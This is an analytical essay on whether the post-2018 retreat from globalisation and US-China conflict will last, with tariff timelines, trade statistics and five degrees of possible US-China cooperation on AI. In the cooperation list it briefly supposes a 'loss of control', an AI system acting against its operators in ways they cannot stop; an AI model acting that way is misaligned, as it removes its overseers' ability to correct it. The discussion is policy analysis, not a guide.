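# Whether de-globalisation and conflict will last, and whether US-China cooperation on AI could be worth more than rivalry

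## The two questions and how things stood in late 2026

For about two decades before the financial crisis of 2008–09, world trade grew faster than the world economy. In the decade after the crisis, it grew more slowly. From 2018 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods, then restricted sales of technology and raw materials the other needed. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led many more governments to ask whether they should rely on rivals for essential supplies. Over the same years, the United States and China became the two leading developers of artificial intelligence. The first question is whether the retreat from open trade, and the rise in conflict alongside it, will last. The second is under what conditions the two countries would each gain more from cooperating on AI than from competing over it.

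### What counts as de-globalisation

Globalisation is the share of trade, investment, information and travel that crosses borders. De-globalisation is a sustained fall in that share. Neither slower growth in trade nor a single bad year counts. Trade plunged at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, but soon recovered.

People often use "de-globalisation" to mean one of three other changes. Fragmentation is a shift of trade and investment away from political rivals and towards friendly countries, whether or not the total falls. Decoupling is a reduction in direct ties between two countries, here the United States and China. Rerouting happens when goods reach the same buyer through a third country, so direct trade falls but the buyer still depends on the original supplier.

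In a hypothetical world of three countries, A buys most of its imports from B, then puts a heavy tariff on B's goods but not on C's. Firms in C start buying parts from B, assembling them and selling the finished goods to A. A's direct imports from B can then fall even though A still relies on parts made in B.

| | Before the tariff | After the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| B's sales to A | 100 | 20 |
| C's sales to A | 20 | 110 (including 60 of B's parts) |
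| B's sales to C | 20 | 80 |
| World trade | 140 | 210 |
| World trade, counting B's parts once | 140 | 150 |
| World output | 1,000 | 1,050 |

Trade between A and B has fallen by 80%, while world trade has grown by half. Most of the fall is rerouting, because A still depends on B for 80 units of value, down from 100, with 20 arriving directly and 60 inside C's goods. A's customs records alone would make the decoupling look larger than it is. The world has not de-globalised either. Trade has risen from 14% of output to 20%, though much of that rise is double counting, because B's parts cross two borders and customs officers record them at both. With the parts counted once, the share has barely moved, from 14% to 14.3%.

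*Growing Threats to Global Trade* (Goldberg and Reed, 2023) presents evidence that the tariffs of 2018 had a similar effect. Trade between the United States and China in the affected products fell, but other countries traded more of them, and the total did not shrink. That finding predates the much higher tariffs of 2025. Goldberg and Reed also saw two possible paths. Governments might restrict only products with a believable military use, or the world might split into rival camps. Narrow restrictions could end US-China trade in chips while barely changing total world trade.

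### Three meanings of "temporary"

The retreat might end within a few years, if the leaders who raised the tariffs leave office or strike a deal and firms return to their old suppliers. It might last decades, until a later generation of governments rebuilds what this one took apart. Or trade might stop falling but never recover its old share.

Much of the argument about whether de-globalisation will last comes from confusing whether trade will stop falling with whether it will recover. Suppose trade fell from 30% of world output to 25% over ten years, then stayed at 25% for the next fifty. An optimist who predicted that the decline would end and a pessimist who predicted that trade would not return to its earlier level would both have been right.

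Each meaning also needs different evidence. Elections and truces help predict the next few years, but they are much less useful for predicting the level at which trade will settle. That level depends partly on money firms have already spent, since a company that has built a factory in a third country will not abandon it merely because a tariff ends. Conflict can take the same three shapes. A ceasefire can come within months, while the sanctions and arms budgets that came with the war can last a generation.

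### Five degrees of cooperation on AI

"Cooperation on AI" covers everything from a meeting to a shared laboratory. Roughly in order of what a government has to give up, the two countries could go in for:

1. Talking. Officials meet and explain what worries them, and neither side promises anything.
2. Warning of incidents. Each government tells the other when something serious goes wrong, such as a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop or reverse. A prompt warning could also keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.
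3. Sharing test methods. Each side shows the other how it checks whether a model is dangerous, without handing over the model. The difficulty is that a good test for a dangerous skill can also serve as a guide to building it.
4. Mutual limits on development. Both sides agree not to build or release certain systems, or to build them more slowly. The likeliest subject is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. (Since September 2026 the White House has used "super intelligence" for AI in general, which is a much looser sense.)
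5. Joint development or sharing of benefits. The two countries build systems together, or each gives the other access to what its systems produce, for instance new medicines.

Governments need not adopt these forms of cooperation in order. They could share medical discoveries without limiting anything. Mutual limits carry much more risk than the other forms. A government loses little by setting up a warning line that its rival ignores, but if it holds back its own laboratories while the rival secretly presses on, it may fall behind in the technology it cares about most. Limits therefore need verification, a way for each side to check that the other is keeping the agreement. They also have to deal with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because nobody can recall a model once copies have spread.

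By late 2026 the US and Chinese governments were talking, and in September they had agreed to set up a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Mutual limits on AI looked a long way off. In Shenzhen in November, US President Donald Trump vowed to block any "globalist regulation" of AI but also called for care with the technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting*. The vow does not strictly rule out a bargain between two countries, since that would not be global regulation, but it does little to encourage one.

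Cooperation could be worth more than rivalry to the world as a whole, or to each of the two states as it judges its own interests. These can differ, since a pause that spared every other country a danger might still make the leading country lose its lead. The main question here is what each state gains in its own judgment, because Washington and Beijing will decide, and neither is likely to sign something that only third parties want. Each state may also count relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with its rival. If an agreement were worth 10 to the United States and 15 to China, both would be better off, but an American official who cared chiefly about the gap might still turn it down.

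### Why one answer bears on the other

A promise is worth more when both sides expect to deal with each other for a long time. Suppose an agreement brings a country a benefit of 10 in its first year and 10 in every later year that it survives, but the country could gain 50 at once by breaking it. If the agreement has a chance *p* of surviving from each year to the next, its expected value is 10 + 10*p* + 10*p*² + ..., or 10/(1 − *p*). With a 90% chance of survival, the agreement is worth 100, and the country does better to keep it. With a 50% chance, the same terms are worth only 20, and the country does better to break it.

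Expectations can matter even in a single round of dealings. Game theorists distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a stag hunt, cooperating is each side's best choice if it expects the other to cooperate, and a bad choice if it does not. If AI is a stag hunt, believing that the hostility is permanent could be enough to cause an AI race, in which each side speeds up its development for fear that the other will get ahead.

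When Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in November, he told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). That is a rather narrow basis for confidence. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a promise that rests on the two men's rapport will not last long unless their successors have their own reasons to keep it.

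Timing also connects the two questions, because AI may advance faster than geopolitics changes. If the decisive choices about frontier AI come in the next few years, a thaw in US-China relations in the 2040s will be too late to affect them. For AI policy, a retreat from globalisation that lasts decades would then be permanent in effect. It is uncertain, however, when those choices will come.

The AI rivalry also affects trade. Export controls are limits that governments place on selling goods abroad. Here they mainly apply to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and they are themselves part of decoupling. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the November détente, along with an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington. So the AI rivalry could keep the trade dispute going in this sector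 even if it ended in all the others.

### From the 2018 tariffs to the 2026 truce

The present truce followed a tariff war that Trump began when he returned to office in 2025, though the wider dispute between the US and China is older. Reuters' *How Trump and Xi went from tariff war to trade truce* (2026) covers the tariff war from its first month.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | The United States raises tariffs on Chinese goods, and China retaliates. Most of the American tariffs outlast the change of president in 2021. |
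| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales to China of advanced chips and chipmaking machines. The rules also cover foreign manufacturers that rely on American technology. |
| February–March 2025 | Trump puts a 10% duty on Chinese goods, citing fentanyl and immigration, then doubles it. China taxes American energy, cars and farm goods, and curbs exports of five metals. |
| April 2025 | Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs add 34% for China. After rapid retaliation the American rate stands at 145% in all and the Chinese rate at 125%. China also curbs exports of rare earths, a group of metals that many high-technology industries need. |
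| May 2025 | Talks in Geneva bring the rates down to 30% and 10% for 90 days. The two sides later add another 90. |
| October 2025 | China widens its rare-earth controls, and Trump answers with a further 100% tariff. Later that month Trump and Xi agree a truce in Busan, South Korea. |
| February 2026 | The US Supreme Court strikes down Trump's emergency tariffs. Trump brings in a temporary 10% duty on all countries under a different law. |
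| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing. They plan a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and China agrees to buy Boeing jets and farm products. |
| July 2026 | The United States puts 12.5% tariffs on 60 trading partners, China among them, over forced labour. |
| September 2026 | Xi visits Washington. The two governments extend the truce to 10 January 2027. |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). |

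At Busan, Trump agreed to trim tariffs. In return, China was to crack down on the chemicals traffickers use to make fentanyl, resume buying American soybeans and pause its rare-earth controls. The deal gave both sides relief from recent measures but did not settle the dispute over chips.

The trade truce was due to run out on 10 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension on 23 September, the day before a Washington summit for which expectations were low (Rao, 2026, *Washington and Beijing extend trade truce despite simmering tensions*). Bessent presented the extra time as a chance to try for one large deal instead of a series of small ones, but did not promise to finish it by January, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He also said China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling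 short on another promise, to buy other farm products. Such promises are among the easiest to check, because ships and tonnages are hard to hide.

China put its side of the extension into effect on 9 November. According to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), an additional 24% tariff on American goods stays suspended, while an additional 10% tariff remains. China also continues to waive export controls on certain critical minerals and to hold off on special port fees for US-linked ships and measures against more than two dozen American firms. These measures are only postponed, and China can let them all return in January without passing anything new.

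The US government has said repeatedly that it means to replace the emergency tariffs struck down by the Supreme Court with others under Section 301, a provision of American trade law against unfair foreign practices. China's tariff commission noted this in November and said it would adjust its own countermeasures according to what the United States does next. Replacing the tariffs could therefore reopen the tariff war even if neither leader intends to.

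The larger deal is still a plan. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed in September to discuss reciprocal tariff cuts on US$30 billion of goods. AsiaOne put the package at US$60 billion, which fits if each side is to cut tariffs on US$30 billion. The new Board of Trade first met, by video, on 13 November, six days before Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. It was the two leaders' third meeting of the year. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which Ng noted he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

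The fourth should come in Miami, at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies (G20) on 14–15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend (Interfax, *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде*, 2026). *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said that by July the United States had already cut back the summit's agenda and presented the event as a setting for the two men to meet. After Miami, negotiators will have less than four weeks before the truce expires.

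## Three views on whether the turn will last

Writers on trade give three broad answers. Some expect the new barriers to come down as their costs mount. Others think relations between states have changed for good and that trade will change with them. A smaller group, who work mainly from trade and investment records, deny that a general retreat from globalisation has begun. These views overlap, and several of the people below believe both that trade will keep growing and that the rules that once governed it are finished.

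### The passing phase

The hopeful case has four premises:

1. Most of the new barriers come from a few governments, above all those of the United States and China.
2. The barriers hurt firms and voters in the countries that put them up, and those people push back.
3. Other countries keep signing trade agreements with one another.
4. Technology keeps making it cheaper to do business across borders.

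If all four hold, trade should go on growing around the barriers while the barriers themselves wear away.

Trade wars can spread, because a country that loses sales in one market sends its goods to another, whose government may then impose its own tariff. In 2025 that mostly did not happen. While Washington and Beijing escalated, countries that account for 75% of world trade held back, according to *From World War Trade to domino regionalism* by Richard Baldwin, a trade economist at the IMD Business School in Lausanne.

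Tariffs have met resistance inside the United States too. In November 2025 Trump cut tariffs on more than 200 everyday products, including coffee, bananas and beef, after the prices of many had risen by more than a tenth, according to Conversable Economist's *World War Trade* (2026). Three months later the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs.

The premise about trade agreements rests on a mechanism that Baldwin proposed in 1993 and calls the domino theory of regionalism. If two countries drop their tariffs on each other's cars, carmakers in a third country pay a duty that their competitors do not, so they press their government to join. Once it does, staying outside the larger bloc costs more, and carmakers in a fourth country start to complain. Baldwin sees this process, which needs no leader, in the European Union's recent deals with India and with Mercosur, the South American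 trade bloc, each of which covers more than $100 billion of trade. The EU has also opened a dialogue with the CPTPP, a 12-country pact centred on the Pacific, but the dialogue has produced no binding commitments so far.

The economist Timothy Taylor points out on his blog, Conversable Economist, that the technologies of shipping, air freight and the container each set off a rise in trade. He cites a World Trade Organization projection that AI could lift world trade by 34–37% by 2040. *The WhatsApp World Order*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, also credits overlapping instant networks with making trade more resilient.

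Taylor concludes that globalisation "doesn't seem to be going away". Steven Altman, who runs a research programme on globalisation at New York University, is more guarded. In *15 Reasons to Be Optimistic About Globalization* (2025), he argues only that a major reversal is far from certain. It is hard to find anyone who explicitly predicts that the openness of 2015 will return.

Critics aim mostly at the premise about technology. In *Globalization*, a set of slides on what economists got wrong, Rodrik (2025) recalls that Bill Clinton compared globalisation to wind and water, and that Tony Blair thought one might as well debate whether autumn should follow summer. Both men spoke within a few years of when trade stopped growing faster than the world economy. Analysts at the consultancy Capital Economics make the same criticism in *America or China*, arguing that globalisation has come in waves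 and that earlier waves ended. If falling costs were the main cause of integration, it should have sped up over the past decade, since technological progress did.

A defender can reply that technology does not have to be unstoppable, as long as it keeps pushing one way while policy goes back and forth. DHL Group's *Sub-Saharan Africa records strong trade growth as globalization reaches record level* reports that world goods trade grew faster in the first six months of 2026 than at any time in 15 years, leaving aside the rebound after COVID-19. American tariffs were at their highest in decades during those months. But goods for AI infrastructure made up 76% of the growth in the first quarter. Unlike a lasting fall in the cost of exchange, a boom in data-centre construction could end.

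The premise about pushback is weaker than it looks. Shoppers notice the price of coffee but not of an imported machine tool, and the November 2025 tariff cuts went to groceries. When the court struck down the emergency tariffs, Trump brought in others under different laws. So far the opposition has won exemptions and delays, but not a reversal.

### The case for lasting change: barriers that create their own defenders

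The best-known statement that the change is permanent came from Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney (2026). In *Davos 2026*, he told the World Economic Forum that the world was in "a rupture, not a transition" and that the old order would not come back. Carney thinks the assumption that rules protect smaller countries has gone. He did not say that trade would shrink, and in the same speech he listed 12 trade and security deals that Canada had signed in six months, plus a new partnership with China.

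Three independent arguments support the claim that the turn is permanent. One concerns domestic politics. Tannebaum, Borden and Oosthuizen argue in *Is global trade and financial fragmentation here to stay* that a tariff draws money and workers into the industries it protects, and that the people in those industries then campaign to keep it. The rest of the country loses more in total than they gain, but each person loses too little to notice.

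Suppose a tariff costs each of 130 million households $10 a year and brings five protected firms $200 million each. The households lose $1.3 billion and the firms gain $1 billion, so the country would be $300 million a year better off without the tariff. But few people would write to a senator over $10, while each firm could spend millions on lobbying and still profit from the tariff.

Tannebaum and colleagues cite a US International Trade Commission review of five industries that received temporary protection. One modernised, and most asked for more protection when the first round ran out. Five cases are not many, but the pattern fits the argument. They also note that the Biden administration kept most of Trump's first tariffs on China, and that the 2018 tariffs on washing machines cost consumers over $815,000 for each job created.

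Their own economic model projects that current tariffs will raise American manufacturing output by 2.25%, cut services output by 0.6% and lower real wages at every skill level. Industrial workers would gain only relative to other workers. The winners would then be the owners of protected firms and people who would otherwise have lost their jobs, a narrower group than the phrase "domestic winners" suggests.

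Tariffs may last even without lobbying. Baldwin, in *New eBook*, calls them "policy placebos" because they let politicians blame foreigners for failures at home. A policy that survives for that reason does not have to work, and its failure might even help it survive by leaving the grievance in place. This is a reason to doubt that costs alone will bring the barriers down.

The argument is too strong, because governments have dismantled protection before. President Kennedy, for example, signed the Trade Expansion Act in 1962 to negotiate tariffs down. If every tariff entrenched itself, there would have been no era of open trade to retreat from. Some of the losers from tariffs are also as concentrated as the winners. American manufacturers need foreign parts to make the goods they export, so a tariff on parts hurts firms that have their own lobbyists.

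One reply is that the liberalisation after 1945 had an unusually powerful sponsor in the United States, and no country is offering to play that part now. The other comes from the Cornell economist Eswar Prasad in *How Geopolitics Overran Globalization*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay republished by Kritik Bakış (2026). He writes that American companies were the natural opponents of tariffs on China, but by 2018 so many were disillusioned with their treatment in the Chinese market that they protested rather little. Concentrated losers can help to reverse tariffs only if they fight them. Prasad's account explains the China tariffs better than it explains tariffs on imports from Canada, where American firms had no such complaint.

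### The case for lasting change: trade ties as weapons

In "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how ties that benefit both sides can give one side power over the other. Economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. For example, a new bank gains most by connecting to the system that other banks already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based service through which banks send each other payment instructions. American officials used its records to track terrorist financing after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the EU.

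In The Wire China's *Soumaya Keynes and Chad Bown on Fighting and Winning Trade Wars* (2026), the economics journalist Soumaya Keynes argues that depending on another country becomes dangerous when that country is willing to exploit the dependence. Britain, she notes, relies heavily on many countries for its trade, and this is often not a problem.

China has shown that the same thing can be done with physical goods. In slides from May 2026, Baldwin judged that American tariffs had backfired while Chinese export controls had worked. A likely reason is that a seller shut out of one market by a tariff can look for another, while a buyer of refined rare earths has almost no other supplier until somebody builds a refinery, which takes years. If governments also conclude that export controls work, they will keep using them after the current dispute ends.

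Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, who became economic counsellor to the International Monetary Fund in 2022, describes a self-reinforcing cycle in The Straits Times' *The world's superpowers are scrambling for an edge* (2026). Integration gives countries ways to put pressure on one another. Countries that feel exposed try to protect themselves with tariffs, subsidies, export controls and military spending, which makes other countries feel more exposed and do the same. Each step may make sense for the government that takes it, but together they leave everyone poorer and less safe. Gourinchas thinks this cycle raises the risk of actual wars as well as economic ones. He says fragmentation is not inevitable, and wants countries to form clusters that share rules and build resilience together.

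One can argue, however, that economic weapons become less effective with use. Each time, the victim learns what to stockpile and where to invest, so a supplier that cuts off its customers today will have fewer of them in ten years. The two sides may also deter each other from using these weapons. At Busan, China paused its rare-earth controls and Trump trimmed tariffs, so both seem to have backed away from a fight. In the abstract of a recent talk, Baldwin treats this kind of fragile peace as the central scenario and calls it "mutual assured disruption".

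But this sort of deterrence lasts only while both sides keep the weapons, so it is hardly a return to how things were before. And a chokepoint loses its force only after other countries have paid for a second set of mines and factories, which will need customers, and probably protection, long after the original scare. In *World War Trade*, Baldwin (2026) therefore expects long quiet spells during which "the weapons will remain deployed".

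The argument is strongest for chips, critical minerals and payment systems, and barely applies to goods such as T-shirts. Capital Economics suggests that toys, furniture and household appliances might be entirely unaffected, because no government regards them as strategic.

### The case for lasting change: a rising China

The third argument is that two powers of this size would be rivals whoever governed them. The political scientist John Mearsheimer gave the starkest version in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He starts from five premises: no authority stands above states to protect them, every great power can attack others, no state can be sure what another intends now or later, each wants above all to survive, and each plans rationally to do so. He concludes that a great power is safest if it dominates its own region and stops any other power from dominating a different one.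 On this view, a China that grows rich enough to dominate Asia will try to, and the United States will try to prevent it, even if neither wishes to harm the other.

Graham Allison reached a related conclusion from history in *Destined for War* (2017), which lists 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counts 12 that ended in war. Allison thinks the strain between the two powers is built into the situation and takes great effort to manage, but he does not think war is inevitable.

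Neither theory is mainly about trade. *Globalization without a US Hegemon* (Trebesch, 2026) makes the connection, summarising Trebesch's work with three co-authors on what they call hegemonic globalisation. Countries trade more with their political partners, because alignment brings compatible rules and more certainty about future access to markets. When one power dominates, others gain by moving closer to it. Each country that does so enlarges the bloc and makes joining it more rewarding, which leads to further integration. As the dominant power weakens, this process reverses. Countries have less reason to align, blocs compete, and the gains from trade shrink.

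Trebesch and colleagues studied more than 70,000 international treaties and found that political alignment tends to come before trade. The two great periods of globalisation also occurred during British and then American dominance, though two cases are weak evidence for a general rule. The researchers' model unexpectedly implies that the old hegemon and its closest allies lose the most, because their firms had relied most heavily on the old arrangement.

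Capital Economics argues that the cause of the turn predates Trump, as we would expect if it is structural. Its analysts place the turning point between the financial crisis of 2008 and Xi's rise to the Chinese leadership in 2012, and call Trump "a symptom rather than a cause". On this view, a new president in 2029 could change how the US conducts the rivalry but could not end it.

Structural theories do not easily explain why Trump's tariffs have fallen on many US allies as well as on China. A country preparing for a long contest with China ought to be seeking allies, and Capital Economics itself warned that treating existing allies this way could break up the American bloc. China's rise did not require tariffs on allies, so this part of the turn looks like the choice of one administration, which another could undo.

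Gourinchas argues instead that the deeper causes of fragmentation lie inside countries, where people who lost out from globalisation rarely forget it. If so, the tariffs on allies might also last, but because of voters rather than the balance of power.

Even if the rivalry is permanent, trade need not collapse. Trebesch notes that Britain and France fought each other repeatedly in the eighteenth century, but neither would give up the gains from their trade for long. Structural rivalry is a good reason to expect fragmentation between blocs, but a much weaker reason to expect de-globalisation.

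### A separation of two countries and no general turn

Altman and a colleague, Caroline Bastian, think much of this debate wrongly assumes that the world has de-globalised. For reports published by the logistics company DHL, they compare international flows of trade, capital, information and people with domestic activity, and they find that international activity has not fallen relative to domestic activity. The large changes involve a few countries in open conflict with one another, chiefly the United States with China and Russia with the West. Altman and Bastian (2023) call this separation between particular countries "decoupling without deglobalization" in *The State of Globalization in 2023*.

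They have held to this view through a second Trump presidency. *DHL Global Connectedness Report 2026* (Altman and Bastian, 2026) argues that people who talk about de-globalisation are mostly reacting to speeches and policies, while the flows have hardly changed. In the past decade only 4–6% of goods trade shifted away from geopolitical rivals, and more of it went to neutral countries than to close allies, the opposite of what we would expect if the world were dividing into camps. In an October 2026 article listed on NYU Stern's *DHL Initiative on Globalization*, Altman added that even the US and China may be less separated than they appear, because the Chinese content in what Americans buy from other countries has fallen only slightly.

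Baldwin agrees about the flows and summed up the trade war in his May slides as "contained but sustained". But he also writes that the old order will not return, which puts him close to Carney. He expects a system with several hubs, chiefly the EU and the CPTPP, each with its own rules and neither run by a superpower. Capital Economics expects two blocs, American and Chinese, and doubts that Europe can anchor a third because its states often struggle to agree. Baldwin argues that trade agreements can spread from country to country without a leader. Total trade cannot show which view of the world economy is right, since its volume could be the same under either arrangement.

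The most serious complaint against Altman and Bastian is that they count shipments and overlook the rules and expectations behind them. Policy Center for the New South's *A New World Trade Architecture with Three Regimes Takes Shape in 2026* (2026) accepts that trade held up better than expected in 2025, but argues that a coherent global system based on consensus and equal treatment no longer exists. A firm that used to buy from the cheapest supplier and now pays for two, in case a government cuts one off, may import as much as before. The statistics would show no retreat, even though the firm's costs have risen and its trust has gone. Extensive trade doesn't guarantee good relations either. Quah (2025), in *Correlated Trade and Geopolitics Driving a Fractured World Order*, finds that economic ties can pull countries together or push them apart, depending on circumstances.

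In a 2024 article with Davis Fattedad, Altman and Bastian called de-globalisation a risk but not yet a reality. They warned that a false belief in it could bring it about, if governments closed their markets because they thought everyone else was doing so. That is a fair reply to people who say that trade is collapsing, but it does not really answer those who say that the rules have gone, because that loss would not show up in measured flows until firms and governments acted on it. Trebesch also found that politics changes before trade does, so today's steady figures might reflect earlier, friendlier politics. But supporters of this theory could explain away any figures if they allowed for any length of delay, so they ought to say how long they are prepared to wait.

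### The facts on which the three views part

Four questions of fact divide the camps.

| | If the phase is passing | If the change is lasting | If only the US and China are separating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and investment flows | Keep growing, and direct US-China trade recovers too | Move steadily towards political friends, and may later fall as a share of output | Hold up everywhere except between the US and China and a few other pairs in conflict |
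| Earlier retreats from trade | Ended once the costs became plain | Began when a dominant power declined, and took decades or a war to end | Were general, with wide retaliation, unlike this one |
| War | Recent wars have separate causes and do not form a trend | Wars become more frequent as economic ties weaken | Wars disrupt trade near the fighting and leave the rest largely intact |
| The policies after their makers leave | Successors drop most of them | Successors keep them or add more | Successors keep the limits on China, and the rest matter little |

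The row on war is the least settled, because the people who write about trade flows have mostly not made predictions about war. Altman and Bastian could be right about trade even if the world is growing more violent. Gourinchas is one of the few here who connect trade and war, mainly by analogy with the early twentieth century.

Whether the policies last is probably the most telling test, but the result could fit more than one view. If the president who takes office in 2029 lifts the tariffs on allies and keeps those on China, that is what Mearsheimer, Altman and Bastian would all expect. The behaviour of American allies would then distinguish Mearsheimer's view from Altman and Bastian's. If the rivalry is structural and pulls whole blocs apart, the allies should be cutting their own ties with China by now. According to DHL Group, they were not doing so as of October 2026.

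## What trade and investment figures show

The movement of trade and investment is the easiest to check of the four facts that divide the camps, because governments count goods at the border every month. These counts can still mislead. Total trade can rise even as its share falls, and a drop in trade between two countries may reflect goods being rerouted through a third.

### The share of activity that crosses borders

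Altman and Bastian build their index for DHL from 13 ratios, such as exports to total output. They put the results on a common scale from 0%, where nothing would cross a border, to 100%, where borders and distance would have no effect. At 100%, a country with a tenth of the world's output would sell abroad about nine-tenths of what it made. Trade and capital each carry 35% of the weight, and information and people each carry 15%.

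In March, DHL's *Globalization holds firm at a record level* (2026) projected the index at 25% for 2025, level with its 2022 record. By October, after stronger data came in on foreign direct investment (FDI), the money companies put into businesses they control abroad, *DHL Globalization Tracker* (Altman and Bastian, 2026) had raised the figure to 25.8%, a new record.

An index like this can rise even when one of the flows it combines is falling, and in 2025 trade grew less relative to domestic activity than capital, information or travel did. About 20% of the value of everything the world produced crossed a border that year, counting each item once. The record is 22%, set in 2008 and nearly matched in 2022. Goods trade has shrunk relative to world output since the financial crisis, although Altman and Bastian find that it has held steady outside China. Services trade has kept growing. Overall,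 trade seems to have levelled off just below its peak.

The value of newly announced foreign investment projects rose slightly relative to world output in 2025, but the number of projects fell. A few very large projects accounted for the rise, and 40% of the total value was in electronics and information technology.

The World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026*, published on 1 December, compares trade with its own past growth. It sets the volume of trade in goods and services in 2010 at 100, fits a constant growth rate to the years 2010–24 and extends that trend to 2026. Using the median of five forecasts, it puts trade in 2026 at 173, about 3% above the trend value of 168. The trend starts after the financial crisis and is slow, so exceeding it does not necessarily mean that trade has regained its pace of the 1990s.

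The World Trade Organization (WTO) expects goods trade to grow by 3.9% in 2026, compared with 2.6% for the world economy (Keaten, 2026, *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%*). In the spring, the WTO forecast only 1.9% growth in goods trade.

### How much of the growth is AI

Much of the surprise came from chips, servers and other data-centre equipment. WTO economists attribute 47% of the growth in goods trade in the first half of 2026 to these AI-enabling goods, Keaten reports. Altman and Bastian, who draw on WTO and OECD research, put the share at 42% for 2025 and 76% for the first quarter of 2026. DHL Group also quotes the 76% figure. These figures can't all rest on the same definitions. Robert Staiger, the WTO's chief economist, says the value of trade in AI-enabling goods grew by 31% in 2025, while Altman and Bastian say 22%. The safest reading is probably that these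 goods accounted for about half of all growth, though they made up only one-sixth of trade in 2025, according to eTrade for all.

By a rough estimate, trade in goods other than AI-enabling ones is growing more slowly than world output. Goods trade grew by 3.5% in the first half of 2026. If AI-enabling goods supplied 47% of that growth, all other goods supplied about 1.9 percentage points. Those other goods make up five-sixths of trade, so they grew by roughly 2.2%, compared with the 2.6% expected for world output over the year. If both rates continued for ten years, trade in these other goods would fall by about 4% relative to output, for example from 20% of output to a little over 19%.

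The calculation is crude. It assumes that AI-enabling goods account for the same share of growth in volume as in value, even though values include price rises. It also covers a period when war in the Persian Gulf had closed the Strait of Hormuz. Middle Eastern exports of liquefied natural gas fell by 47% and of crude oil by nearly a quarter, though other suppliers limited the worldwide falls to about 1% for gas and 6% for crude oil. Ordinary trade would presumably have done better without the war. If there had been no AI boom, companies would also have spent some of the money that went into AI on other things, many of them imported.

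The dependence on AI investment is greatest in the United States. Altman and Bastian cite an estimate that American imports would have fallen by 10% in 2025 without it, instead of rising modestly. The tariffs therefore reduced American imports of many goods, but imports for data centres kept the total from falling.

The World Bank's *Trade Watch* (2026) credits fairly low shipping costs and supply chains that adapted quickly, as well as AI, with keeping trade growing. American buyers also boosted trade by rushing to import before the 2025 tariffs took effect, but that can only happen once. In the spring, WTO economists called the strength of AI investment "a big question mark for 2026 and beyond", according to The Standard (2026). They had expected investment to slow as the market filled up, but trade in AI-enabling goods grew by 67% in value in the first half of the year.

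If the AI boom ended and trade in AI-related goods fell by a quarter, world goods trade would fall by about 4%. A slump in one industry would give little reason to expect a lasting decline in trade. The boom also seems to have made 2025 and 2026 poor years for judging the effect of tariffs.

### The United States and China

Direct trade between the US and China peaked at 3.6% of world trade in 2015, then fell to 2.7% in 2024 and 2.0% in the first three quarters of 2025, according to DHL. Altman and Bastian, using slightly revised figures, put it at 1.6% for January to May 2026. Investment has fallen further. Deals in which an American company buys a Chinese one, or the reverse, made up 1.5% of cross-border mergers and acquisitions in 2016 and 0.2% in the first eight months of 2026.

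On average across trade, capital, information and people, China's share of American international flows has fallen by 48% since 2016, and the American share of China's has fallen by 44%. This is a large change for the two countries but a minor one for the world. If the remaining trade between them stopped and none of it went elsewhere, world goods trade would shrink by less than 2%.

Altman and Bastian find that only 4–6% of flows moved away from rivals in a decade. This too is a small change in world trade but a large one in trade between rivals. They use a list by Capital Economics that sorts countries into an American camp, a Chinese camp and the unaligned. Only 12% of world goods trade in 2025 was between the two camps, because friendly countries already did most of their business with each other. If even 4% of world trade left those routes, they must have carried about 16% before, so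 the rival camps gave up roughly a quarter of their trade with one another.

But most of it comes from the United States, China and Russia. Among close American allies, China's average share of flows has fallen by only 4% since 2016, and they now import more from China than before.

### Sorting countries by their votes

Instead of making a list by hand, other economists usually follow the political scientists Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten, who in 2017 used votes in the UN General Assembly to place each country on a line. Countries that vote alike sit close together. A country's position is called its "ideal point", and the gap between two countries' ideal points is their geopolitical distance. Researchers can use this distance directly, or divide the line into two blocs with a non-aligned group between them.

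The next step is to ask how much two countries would trade if politics played no part. For this economists use a gravity model, named after Newton's law:

predicted trade = *G* × (output of A × output of B) ÷ distance

Here *G* is a constant estimated from the data. Predicted trade quadruples if both economies double in size, and halves if the distance between them doubles. Modern versions estimate how strongly distance affects trade, and also allow for factors such as a common language or the pair's usual past trade. The test for fragmentation adds a term for pairs in different blocs after a given date. If that term is negative, trade between blocs has fallen short of what size, distance and past trade would predict, compared with trade within blocs.

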